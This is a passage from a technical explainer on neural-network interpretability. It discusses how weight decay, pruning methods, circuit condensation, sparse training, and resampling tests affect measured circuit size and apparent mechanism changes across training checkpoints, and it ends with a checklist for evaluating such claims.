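Role tests can show whether the network has changed its method, if researchers have worked out both methods. Researchers can also disable each circuit in turn at checkpoints around the change. If a new method is replacing an old one that uses different parts, there may be a period when the network can do the task with either circuit alone disabled.

To measure the effect of confidence, researchers can multiply the early checkpoint's logits by a constant so that its average logit difference matches the later checkpoint's, then search for the circuit again. This doesn't change the model's answers or any part's relative contribution. In the earlier example, ten neurons' contributions grew from 0.2 to 0.5 each. Multiplying the early logits by 2.5 would cut the circuit from eight neurons to four under the absolute threshold, so confidence would explain the entire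 decrease. If the early scores are the problem, a removal pass at both checkpoints should reduce the difference in circuit size, because it tests each part directly.

### Changing the learning rule

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues tested the role of regularization directly in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026). They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add modulo 31. They varied the learning rule, which turns the network's errors into changes to its weights, and kept the task, data and starting weights the same.

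The standard training rule was Adam, a common procedure that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, the slope of the loss. The version used here adds weight decay to the gradient before this division. Suppose one neuron's gradient has size 1 and another's has size 0.01, and weight decay adds a term of size 0.1 to each. Adam makes both updates about the same size, but the first mostly improves the answers, while the second mostly shrinks the neuron's weights. As a result, the weights of neurons with small gradients shrink toward zero.

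To prevent this, the team rescaled the gradient of every neuron in the first hidden layer to the layer's average gradient size, without changing its direction. They call this credit equalization. In the example, both gradients would become about 0.5, five times the decay term.

They then estimated how many neurons the layer was using from the size of each neuron's outgoing weights:

effective number of neurons = (sum of the sizes)² ÷ (sum of the squared sizes)

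Four neurons with sizes 2, 2, 0 and 0 count as 4² ÷ 8 = 2. Four equal neurons count as 4. To find out whether the gradient itself mattered or only its balance with weight decay, the team compared four versions of the rule:

| Change to each first-layer neuron's update | Effective neurons, out of 256 | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 99.5% |
| Equalize the gradient | 254 | 97.6% |
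| Keep the gradient, rescale the decay to give the same balance | 254 | 97.9% |
| Equalize the gradient, rescale the decay to restore the old balance | 147 | 99.6% |

Changing the decay alone had the same effect as equalizing the gradient, and restoring the old balance cancelled that effect. So in this network, weight decay concentrates the computation by removing neurons whose gradients are too small to offset it. Tripling the decay also lowered the effective number at all three learning rates tested, but only from 152–160 to 136–146.

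The same pressure acts after a network has learned the task. Sager and colleagues copied trained networks at epoch 20,000 and trained the copies for 30,000 more epochs with the other rule. Switching to equalization raised the effective number from 157 to 254. Switching from equalization to the standard rule lowered it from 253 to 185, and it was still falling when training ended. Copies that kept their original rule hardly changed. The learning rule can therefore cause late shrinkage without any change in the task or data, and with little change in accuracy.

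In an ordinary run with the standard rule, however, most of the shrinkage came earlier. Nearly all the neurons were in use at about epoch 100, when the network had fitted its training pairs. The share of neurons in use had fallen to 59–67% by the time accuracy on unseen pairs reached 95%, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, and it changed little afterwards. The shortest-path and agreement circuits, in contrast, shrank mostly after the network had learned the task.

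The experiment also suggests that alignment alone doesn't make circuits small. The equalized networks had larger circuits even though their neurons were better aligned, with an average of 88% of the strength of a neuron's input weights at a single frequency, compared with 67% under the standard rule. Confidence doesn't explain the difference in circuit size either, because the right answer led the best wrong one by about the same margin, 5.0 under the standard rule and 5.2 with equalization.

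The networks also all used the same method. Another known algorithm for modular addition, the pizza algorithm, also uses frequencies, but its scores depend on the difference between the two inputs. Sager and colleagues checked for it with a statistic that earlier researchers had measured at 0.17 for a pizza network and 0.85 for one that adds angles. The statistic was above 0.97 for all their networks that grokked.

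The effect depends on the network and the training procedure. In a transformer modelled on the one Nanda and colleagues studied, about 96% of the MLP neurons were already in use by this measure, and equalization made no difference. The cleanup phase in that kind of network may remove unneeded frequencies without concentrating the computation in a small share of the neurons.

The team also trained a language model with 30 million weights on simple stories. With the standard rule, about 24% of its MLP neurons ended up nearly unused, meaning their outgoing weights were less than a tenth of the average size. Balancing each neuron's decay against its gradient reduced this to 1.3%. AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, reduced it to 0.9%. A shrinking circuit in a language model trained with AdamW would therefore need another explanation, such as a change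 in which neurons serve a particular task.

### Why two pruning methods give different sizes

The effective number describes the weights, not how many neurons are sufficient. To measure that, Sager and colleagues removed neurons from the first hidden layer without retraining and counted how many were left just before accuracy on unseen pairs fell below 95%. Magnitude pruning removes the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first. Greedy pruning tries every remaining neuron, removes the one whose loss does the least damage on the training pairs, and repeats. These are the averages over five runs:

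| Network | Neurons in the layer | Effective neurons | Left by greedy pruning | Left by magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, standard rule | 256 | 152 | 70 | 88 |
| Adam with equalization | 256 | 254 | 155 | 215 |
| AdamW | 256 | 238 | 77 | 142 |
| Adam, standard rule | 2,048 | 344 | 73 | 143 |
| Adam with equalization | 2,048 | 2,046 | 171 | 1,692 |
| Adam with an extra decaying multiplier on each neuron | 2,048 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

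The methods' results differ most when the neurons have similar weights. Suppose a task needs two signals, and three neurons carry each of them with equal strength. Greedy pruning can remove two copies of each signal and leave two neurons. Magnitude pruning removes equally weighted neurons in an arbitrary order, so it may remove all three copies of one signal first. The circuit then fails at the third removal, and the smallest working circuit found has four neurons.

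In the wide networks, equalization made the circuit 12 times as large as measured by magnitude pruning, but only 2.4 times as large as measured by greedy pruning. If weights became more uneven between two checkpoints, a researcher who ranked neurons by weight could report a large fall in circuit size even though the number of neurons needed had fallen much less. The AdamW network also shows that a layer can use nearly all its neurons for a computation when fewer than a third would be enough.

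Greedy pruning still found circuits of very different sizes for the same method of adding. In every run with the wide networks, the equalized circuit was at least seven times as large as the one with the extra multiplier. The fixed threshold doesn't explain this. The network with the multiplier started at 97.2% accuracy and the other two at 99.8%, so it had less accuracy to lose before reaching the threshold and should have needed more neurons. When the team instead stopped pruning two percentage points below each network's starting accuracy, the order stayed the same, with 18 neurons for the multiplier, 97 for the standard rule and 252 for equalization. Greedy pruning doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit, so these differences may partly reflect how easily the search can find a small one.

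### Training a model to need fewer edges

Senthil Kumar's Circuit Condensation deliberately trains a language model to do one task through a smaller circuit. It freezes the model's original weights and adds a low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable weights that adjusts them. Each round adds training to the search described earlier:

1. Score the remaining edges and cut the lowest-scoring ones.
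2. Train only the adapter, for up to 500 steps, so that the circuit's output probabilities match the original model's.
3. On held-back examples, check that both the circuit and the full adapted model stay within 0.05 of the required accuracy. Also check that the full model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rises by no more than 5% on a general sample.
4. Keep the smaller circuit if it passes. Otherwise, restore the previous circuit and adapter and try a smaller cut.

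Step 2 trains on the model's full set of output probabilities because training on the right answers alone could make the remaining edges do the task in a new way. Training on the full probabilities still doesn't guarantee that the internal method stays the same.

Senthil Kumar tried four tasks in eight models with up to 4 billion weights. The strongest published method in the comparison scores the unchanged model's edges once with integrated gradients. It found a larger circuit than Senthil Kumar's in 30 of the 32 combinations of task and model. Its circuit was 8.1 times as large on average, and 316 times as large at most. The average was about 18 times for both indirect object identification and induction, 5.1 times for agreement, and 2.7 times for completing Python documentation. In GPT-2 small, Senthil Kumar's indirect object circuit had 58 edges, compared with 256 in the unchanged model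 at the same accuracy.

Running the same search with the weights frozen gave a larger circuit in 29 of the 32 combinations, by an average factor of 7.4. Most of the reduction therefore came from changing the weights, not from searching more carefully.

### How small the condensed circuits really are

Nineteen circuits had 13 edges or fewer, so Senthil Kumar could test all 5,952 subsets of their edges. In 11 of the circuits, no smaller subset passed. Seven of the other eight had between one and three unnecessary edges, and the eighth had 12 edges when three were enough.

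The paper calls the 11 circuits exactly minimal. In the terms used earlier, they are subset-minimal, since the tests covered only edges inside each circuit. They may not be cardinally minimal, because a smaller circuit could exist that uses edges the search had already removed. None of the agreement circuits was small enough to test this way, and most of those that were small enough came from two Gemma models, so the result is weak evidence about the larger circuits. Most edges in the larger circuits could be removed individually without lowering accuracy by 0.05 or more.

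Another experiment trained the choice of edges and the adapter together, without the rounds. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, it found a valid circuit of five edges, while the rounds had stopped at 58. But in 20 of the 32 combinations it found no circuit that kept both task accuracy and general ability, although it tried only a few settings for most of them.

The condensed circuits also have drawbacks that are easy to miss. The edge counts leave out the adapter and everything that happens inside a head or MLP block. On a separate collection of Wikipedia text that wasn't used for checks during the rounds, the adapted models' perplexity was typically 9% higher than the original models'. The circuits may also work only with corrupted values outside them. Two of the documentation circuits fell to zero accuracy when averages replaced these values.

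### What condensation says about ordinary training

Condensation shows that neither the task nor the model's general architecture fixes the size of a circuit, because a modest change to the weights can make far fewer edges sufficient. In the typical combination, all the remaining edges were already in the circuit found in the unchanged model, compared with 8% of random edges. A circuit could therefore shrink during ordinary training as the model comes to rely on fewer of the edges it already uses.

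The condensation result doesn't show that ordinary training does this. Weight decay penalizes weights throughout the network, while condensation disables chosen edges, trains the model to work without them, and restores them if removing them does too much damage. Condensation also targets one task at a time. After the model had been condensed for one task, circuits for the other three were typically no easier to find than before.

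Senthil Kumar also ran the adapter training without removing any edges, and the attribution scores stayed as spread out as before. This is weak evidence about ordinary training, because a new adapter normally does not change the model's output at first. With no edges removed, the model already matches the original, so the adapter has almost nothing to learn.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the task's correct answers is a better comparison. It roughly halved the size of the circuits, but condensed circuits were still 4.7 times smaller on average. Fine-tuning also raised perplexity on general text by 37%, so it may have concentrated the task partly by weakening other abilities. To connect condensation with natural shrinkage, researchers could condense an early and a late checkpoint from the same training run. If the resulting circuits were similar in size, the early network would already have had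 edges that could support a compact circuit.

### Training with few nonzero weights

Regularization can also be much stronger than usual from the start of training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains language models with most weights forced to be exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The researchers compared a sparse model with an ordinary, dense one that predicted text about equally well. For each of several small tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached each of a range of losses. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller across the range. Disabling only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

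A replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed the difference in size. Sparse models had smaller circuits for choosing pronouns and for indirect objects. On a third task, involving questions, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. The replication zeroed the parts it removed because this usually gave much smaller circuits, so the sizes it reports also depend on that choice.

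Varying the number of nonzero weights is similar to varying the strength of a penalty. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that, for a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off. The result supports the view that pressure on the weights can make circuits compact, but the paper compares separate trained models instead of following one circuit as it shrinks.

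The experiment also can't separate the removal of redundant weights from the alignment of features with neurons. The sparse circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, so the constraint may do both. Counting directions as well as neurons in the matched sparse and dense models would help separate the two effects. The method is unlikely to replace ordinary training, because it requires new models that take an extremely large amount of compute to train and run.

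### When fine-tuning spreads or moves the work

Further training doesn't always concentrate a behaviour. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, spreads attribution scores over more edges. As Senthil Kumar points out, they measured this with every edge open, not within a sufficient circuit. Suppose four edges contribute 6, 4, 0 and 0 to a score before fine-tuning, and 6, 2, 1 and 1 afterwards. Four edges now contribute instead of two, but a circuit that has to keep half of the score still needs only the first edge.

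Senthil Kumar's reinforcement-learning runs don't show whether circuits grow. One method concentrated the scores in all ten combinations tested, while another spread them in seven of ten but also ruined the models' predictions. In most of the runs he checked, the models almost never received a reward, and in the rest they nearly always did, so they had little to learn from. A useful test would be to find the smallest sufficient circuit before and after successful fine-tuning, using the same inputs and threshold.

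Fine-tuning can also change which parts of a network perform a task. Senthil Kumar cites *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) among the studies showing that fine-tuning can make an earlier circuit out of date. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied a more drastic change in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They compared two language models that generate text from left to right with versions that other researchers had retrained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides.

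For each model, Kong and colleagues kept the 1,000 edges with the highest attribution scores on each of four tasks. The original and retrained models shared between about 16 and 450 of these edges (a Jaccard similarity of 0.008 to 0.290). On a task that requires combining numbers to reach a target, the important parts also moved to much earlier layers. Because the number of edges was fixed, these results can't show whether the circuits shrank. They do show that a circuit found before this kind of retraining can miss most of the edges that matter afterwards, so a trace that continues into the retraining needs a new search.

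## How the record can mislead and how to check it

A series of circuits can show a change that didn't happen in the network or miss one that did. The previous section covered errors caused by a test getting easier or a search getting more accurate. Other errors come from the choice among several working circuits, the sample of inputs, and parts that work only when others fail. A few extra tests reveal most of these.

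### Several circuits can pass the same test

If a network contains more than one sufficient circuit, a search may return one of them at one checkpoint and another at the next. The record then shows a change of mechanism, although both circuits may have worked the whole time.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the working circuits in a network small enough to test every possible circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit as its own network, and 85 made no errors. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 working circuits.

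These totals include circuits that are larger than necessary, so some of the 85 may contain others. Keeping only the smallest would shorten the list, but Méloux and colleagues see no good reason to dismiss an entirely different circuit just because it has one more node.

A language model can also contain very different circuits that each suffice for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used learned masks to find a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each gave the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.041. Random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches of this kind, the average circuit had about 930 edges, but only 11 edges appeared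 in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a language model has many mechanisms for one task and that no single circuit is *the* mechanism, but their results also fit a more modest reading. With only the 11 shared edges, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time, and with only three of them, 86.7%. When the team banned those three edges, the search found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. The large circuits were therefore far from minimal and differed mostly in edges that added little accuracy. Low overlap between circuits of a thousand edges is weak evidence that the smallest circuits differ as much.

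To find out whether the network changed or the search merely chose differently, researchers can test each circuit with the weights from the other checkpoint:

| Earlier circuit, later weights | Later circuit, earlier weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Both circuits worked at both checkpoints, and the search chose differently |
| Passes | Fails | The later circuit became sufficient, and the earlier one still is |
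| Fails | Passes | The earlier circuit stopped being sufficient, and the later one already was |
| Fails | Fails | The network changed which parts it needs |

When the invented network moved its comparison from *L1* to *L2*, both of these tests would have failed, so that change was real.

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a similar exchange between sets of inputs. They extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, using words of different frequency, and rarer words gave larger circuits with different edges. But edges that appeared in only one group's circuits also helped with the other groups' words. A core shared by most groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests found separate mechanisms. A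 researcher who changed the vocabulary between two checkpoints could therefore report both shrinkage and a new mechanism when neither had happened.

Circuits that look different can also behave differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found this by varying the settings of a search on one task in one model. The smallest circuits differed the most in behavior.

### Putting an error band on circuit size

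Even with fixed settings, a search gives different circuits for different samples of prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in their work on circuit discovery as statistical estimation. When they ablated every edge in GPT-2 small separately for each prompt, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its average. With attribution patching, it was often larger than the average, so the ranking of edges depends heavily on which prompts the researcher uses.

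The team then used the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the original prompts, allowing repeats. They drew 100 samples and reran the whole search on each. The average Jaccard similarity between the resulting circuits was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Entirely new prompts of the same kind gave 0.790, and paraphrases gave 0.799. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts, which may be one reason the circuits were less stable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average similarity is above 0.8.

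They studied finished models, but the same procedure can put an error band on a curve of circuit size:

1. Draw 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts used for the search. Keep the prompts for the final test separate.
2. At every checkpoint, rerun the whole search on each sample, including the choice of circuit size. Use the same 100 samples throughout.
3. Sort the 100 sizes at each checkpoint and drop the five smallest and the five largest. The remaining range is the error band.
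4. To compare two checkpoints, divide the later size by the earlier one for each sample, then make a band for these ratios in the same way.

Suppose the band runs from 30 to 60 edges at one checkpoint and from 22 to 45 at the next. The fall may be real even though the bands overlap, because a sample that gives a large circuit at one checkpoint may also give a large one at the other. Dividing the later size by the earlier one within each sample takes this into account. If the band for these ratios runs from 0.6 to 0.9, the circuit shrank in nearly every sample. If it runs from 0.6 to 1.3, the fall could well be noise.

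Repeating the search on resampled prompts takes less compute when the search scores all the edges once. Each edge's score is an average over prompts, so researchers can store the scores from each prompt and average them again for every sample. They then need to repeat only the edge selection and the sufficiency tests.

The band shows only how circuit size varies with the choice of prompts. Size can also depend on the settings. In Méloux and colleagues' date-range experiment, described earlier, six combinations of settings gave circuits of 10 to 28 edges that disagreed with the full model about equally often. The band also can't correct for a search that overestimates circuit size in every sample, which might happen early in training if attribution scores are poor.

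Some software for finding circuits now checks whether the circuit stays the same across data samples. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit that repeats the search on three resampled datasets and reports the average Jaccard similarity of the circuits. Three datasets can be enough to warn that a circuit is unstable, but they are too few to give an error band. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) instead proposes CEAP, a new scoring method that makes circuits vary less between samples.

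The circuits are noisy but not meaningless. They were more stable than random circuits of the same size, scoring 0.27 compared with 0.42 on the measure of instability used in *Explanation Multiplicity*.

### Parts that work only when others fail

In their circuit for indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues found backup heads, which take over only when other heads fail. According to Chen and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues described similar self-repair in 2023 and called it the "hydra effect".

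Backups distort any measure based on ablating one part of the intact network at a time. Suppose one head supplies the whole of a logit difference of 4, so ablating it lowers the difference by 4. Later in training, a backup forms that supplies 3 when the main head is ablated. Ablating the main head now lowers the difference by only 1, so its measured importance falls by three-quarters even though it does exactly what it did before. The backup would score zero, because ablating it alone changes nothing.

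Testing edges one at a time can miss how they interact. When Chen and colleagues cut any one of their three core edges from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. Single cuts alone would have made all three edges look dispensable. The edges form a chain from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output, so they aren't spare copies of one another. It is unclear which other parts compensated when only one edge was cut.

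One remedy is to ablate parts in pairs, as Senthil Kumar did in his condensed circuits, where he found dependencies that single-edge tests had missed. A circuit of 13 edges has only 78 pairs to test, but equally accurate circuits in the unchanged models typically needed 55 times as many tests. For these larger circuits, a researcher can instead ablate the most important parts together, then score the remaining parts again to see which have gained importance.

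The ordinary sufficiency test avoids the error in the example. With everything else disabled, the main head produces a logit difference of 4 at both checkpoints, whether or not a backup exists. So a falling importance score is weak evidence that a part has left the circuit, unless the circuit also works without it.

### Circuits tied to one kind of sentence

The three core edges in GPT-2 small looked essential partly because the task mixes two sentence forms. The right name comes first in sentences that begin "When Mary and John", like the earlier example, and second in those that begin "When John and Mary". When Chen and colleagues searched for circuits for each form separately, they found accurate circuits that used none of the three edges.

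*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits, and argues that one circuit is unlikely to explain a task that people can phrase in many ways. The similarity of 0.799 between circuits from paraphrased prompts is more encouraging, but it comes from only two tasks, indirect objects and date ranges.

Across a series of checkpoints, a circuit may appear to form early or late depending on the sentence form tested. It may also appear to shrink because the model has developed a special route for the tested form, even though a circuit that covers several forms has not shrunk. To detect these effects, researchers can leave one sentence form out of the search and test every circuit on it. They can also search for each form separately and for all of them together. These checks are useful because a circuit can depend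 heavily on the sentence form. In Pythia-1b, adding one adverb cut the agreement circuit's swap sufficiency to 42%.

### A small circuit for the wrong algorithm

The record can look the same whether a network trims surplus parts or replaces a long method with a shortcut. In both cases, the score stays level while the circuit shrinks. The reachability network described earlier, for example, had a tiny circuit and a perfect score, but it used the shortcut of checking distances.

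Interpreting the parts of a circuit doesn't always show which algorithm it uses. For each of the 85 circuits that computed XOR, Méloux and colleagues looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit that fitted the neurons' activity.

Role tests are stricter, but when Méloux and colleagues applied a similar test to two different algorithms for XOR, both passed perfectly in the same network. Altogether, they found 159 ways to match the steps of the two algorithms to groups of neurons.

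XOR is an extreme case because it has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves little room for two algorithms to behave differently. In the invented run on finding the larger of two numbers, a single well-chosen test distinguished comparing first from adding first. A pass on the role test means more when a plausible rival algorithm fails it, so it helps to test the rival too. Testing inputs on which the shortcut and the intended algorithm give different answers is just as useful, and it doesn't require knowing which parts carry out which step.

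### Whether the circuit belongs to the task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani test circuits for two further properties, consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if most of the same parts matter for every example of the task, and specific if it differs meaningfully from the circuits for other tasks. The tests covered six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights.

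For each of 1,000 examples, they kept the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit was then every part that appeared in at least half of these lists. To measure consistency, they calculated how much of each example's list the task's circuit covered. To measure specificity, they ablated the task's own circuit, then the circuits of the other five tasks, and compared the losses in accuracy. These are the results when they scored parts with integrated gradients:

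| Unit | Typical share of an example's list covered by the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were therefore consistent but hardly specific, and circuits of neurons were the reverse. Much of the overlap between tasks came from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks.

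The low consistency of the neuron lists may be partly due to their length. Each list holds one-tenth of a model's neurons, or more than 20,000, while Yao and colleagues needed only a few dozen at the subject's position to control agreement. Many of the neurons in each list probably matter very little, and there is no reason to expect those to recur. Li and Subramani found low consistency in smaller lists too, but even their smallest held 1% of the neurons, or over 2,000.

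Low specificity may also reflect the model itself, since models may really use the same parts for many tasks, as Li and Subramani point out. But it still limits what a series of circuits can show. If the circuit for addition appears at step 5,000 and removing it damages every other task equally, the model may have acquired parts that many tasks use at that step and learned to add at another time. Researchers can check this by ablating circuits for unrelated tasks at the same checkpoints. A complementary test, from Hanna and colleagues, is to run one task's circuit on another task to see whether it suffices there too.

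A related problem is that removing any large set of parts will do some damage. To control for this, Li and Subramani compared removing each circuit with removing a random set of parts from outside it, of the same size and with the same mix of heads and blocks. They counted only the extra damage as evidence that the circuit was necessary. Removing the circuits for a logic task did little more damage than removing the random sets, even though the heads and blocks in those circuits were highly consistent.

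Falling consistency can look like a shrinking circuit. Suppose every sentence uses ten neurons throughout training, but the number shared by all sentences falls from eight to three. A list of the shared neurons would shrink, even though a circuit that has to work for all the sentences would probably grow. This may matter in practice, because Li and Subramani found that consistency in OLMo-2-1B peaked within the first 32 billion training tokens and then declined.

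One study found that the choice of scoring method can affect a circuit more than the choice of task. For the same task, integrated gradients and relevance patching gave circuits of heads and blocks with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56 when both were found with integrated gradients. A researcher who changed the scoring method partway through a series could easily mistake the resulting difference for a complete reorganisation of the circuit.

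### What a stability guarantee covers

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned repeated searches into a formal guarantee. Their method wraps around any search algorithm:

1. Make 1,000 random subsets of the data by deleting each input with a fixed probability, for example 0.6.
2. Run the search on every subset and count how often it includes each part.
3. Keep a part if it almost always appears, such as in more than 95% of the circuits. Rule it out if it almost never does. Treat all other parts as undecided and leave them out of the circuit.

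The guarantee follows from the deletions. Suppose someone replaces one input in the dataset. That input is absent from 60% of the subsets, and for those the search gives the same result as before. So at most 40% of the votes can change, and a part with more than 95% of the votes keeps a majority. If someone replaces two inputs, both are absent from only 36% of the subsets, so up to 64% of the votes could change, and the guarantee no longer holds. In general, with deletion probability *p* and voting threshold *t*, it covers *r* changes as long as:

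*p*^*r* ≥ 1.5 − *t*

A higher deletion probability covers more changes but gives each search less data. With enough data, Anani and colleagues could cover up to 59 changes. Because they reused stored calculations, 1,000 searches took about 2.4 times as long as one.

Certified circuits were also smaller. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the ordinary search needed 30% of the edges to reach its best accuracy of 100%, and the certified circuit needed 13%. In an image classifier, many of the undecided neurons responded to things that tend to appear alongside the object, such as the wrist under a digital watch. Leaving them out made the circuit for digital watches more accurate.

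The guarantee covers only small changes to the data. Other settings could still produce a different circuit, and a shortcut that works on nearly every input would also be stable.

Voting can also remove parts that the circuit needs. In the earlier network that labelled drawings, nodes *p* and *q* both carried colour. If each search picked one of them at random, neither would get 95% of the votes, and the certified circuit couldn't tell red from blue. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend a looser rule that keeps the edges most searches select, but it could fail in the same way. Researchers therefore have to repeat the sufficiency test after the vote. They should also report how many parts are undecided at every checkpoint. If a part's share of the votes slips from 96% to 94%, the circuit gets smaller only because the search has become less consistent.

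### A checklist for a published claim

A hypothetical paper studies a language model that must continue "The word is apple. I would like" with "an". The paper claims that between steps 10,000 and 20,000, the circuit for choosing "a" or "an" shrank from 120 edges to 40 and switched to a new mechanism. The evidence is one search at each of those two steps. Accuracy was 98% both times, and the two circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23.

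| Question | Result in the invented case | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers use the same test at both steps, and could the model do the task? | Same inputs, units, replacement values and threshold, and high accuracy | None |
| Is the fall larger than the noise in the search? | The later circuit is smaller in all 100 bootstrap samples | The choice of prompts doesn't explain the fall |
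| Does the circuit need every part? | A removal pass leaves 70 edges and 36 edges | The circuit shrank by about half, not two-thirds |
| Does each circuit work at the other step? | The earlier circuit works at both steps, the later one only at step 20,000 | A smaller circuit became sufficient, but nothing shows a switch of mechanism |
| Can other parts take over? | Ablating the later circuit leaves accuracy at 80% | The model has other ways to do much of the task |
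| Does the circuit work on other sentence forms? | Both circuits also pass when the prompt is a question | The result isn't tied to one form |
| Does it use the algorithm named in the claim? | The full model writes "an hour", but both circuits write "a hour" | The circuits go by spelling, and other parts handle the exceptions |
| Does it do better than the controls? | Random circuits of the same size fail, and so does the circuit for "is" and "are" | The circuit is specific to this task, at least by these tests |
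| Does the same thing happen in other training runs? | The researchers tested only one | The date and the sizes may be peculiar to this run |

To claim that a circuit *formed* at a given step, researchers also need to search the checkpoint before it. Even if they find nothing, a better search might have found a circuit there.

The invented evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper makes: in one training run, the smallest circuit found for choosing an article by spelling shrank from about 70 edges to about 36 between steps 10,000 and 20,000.
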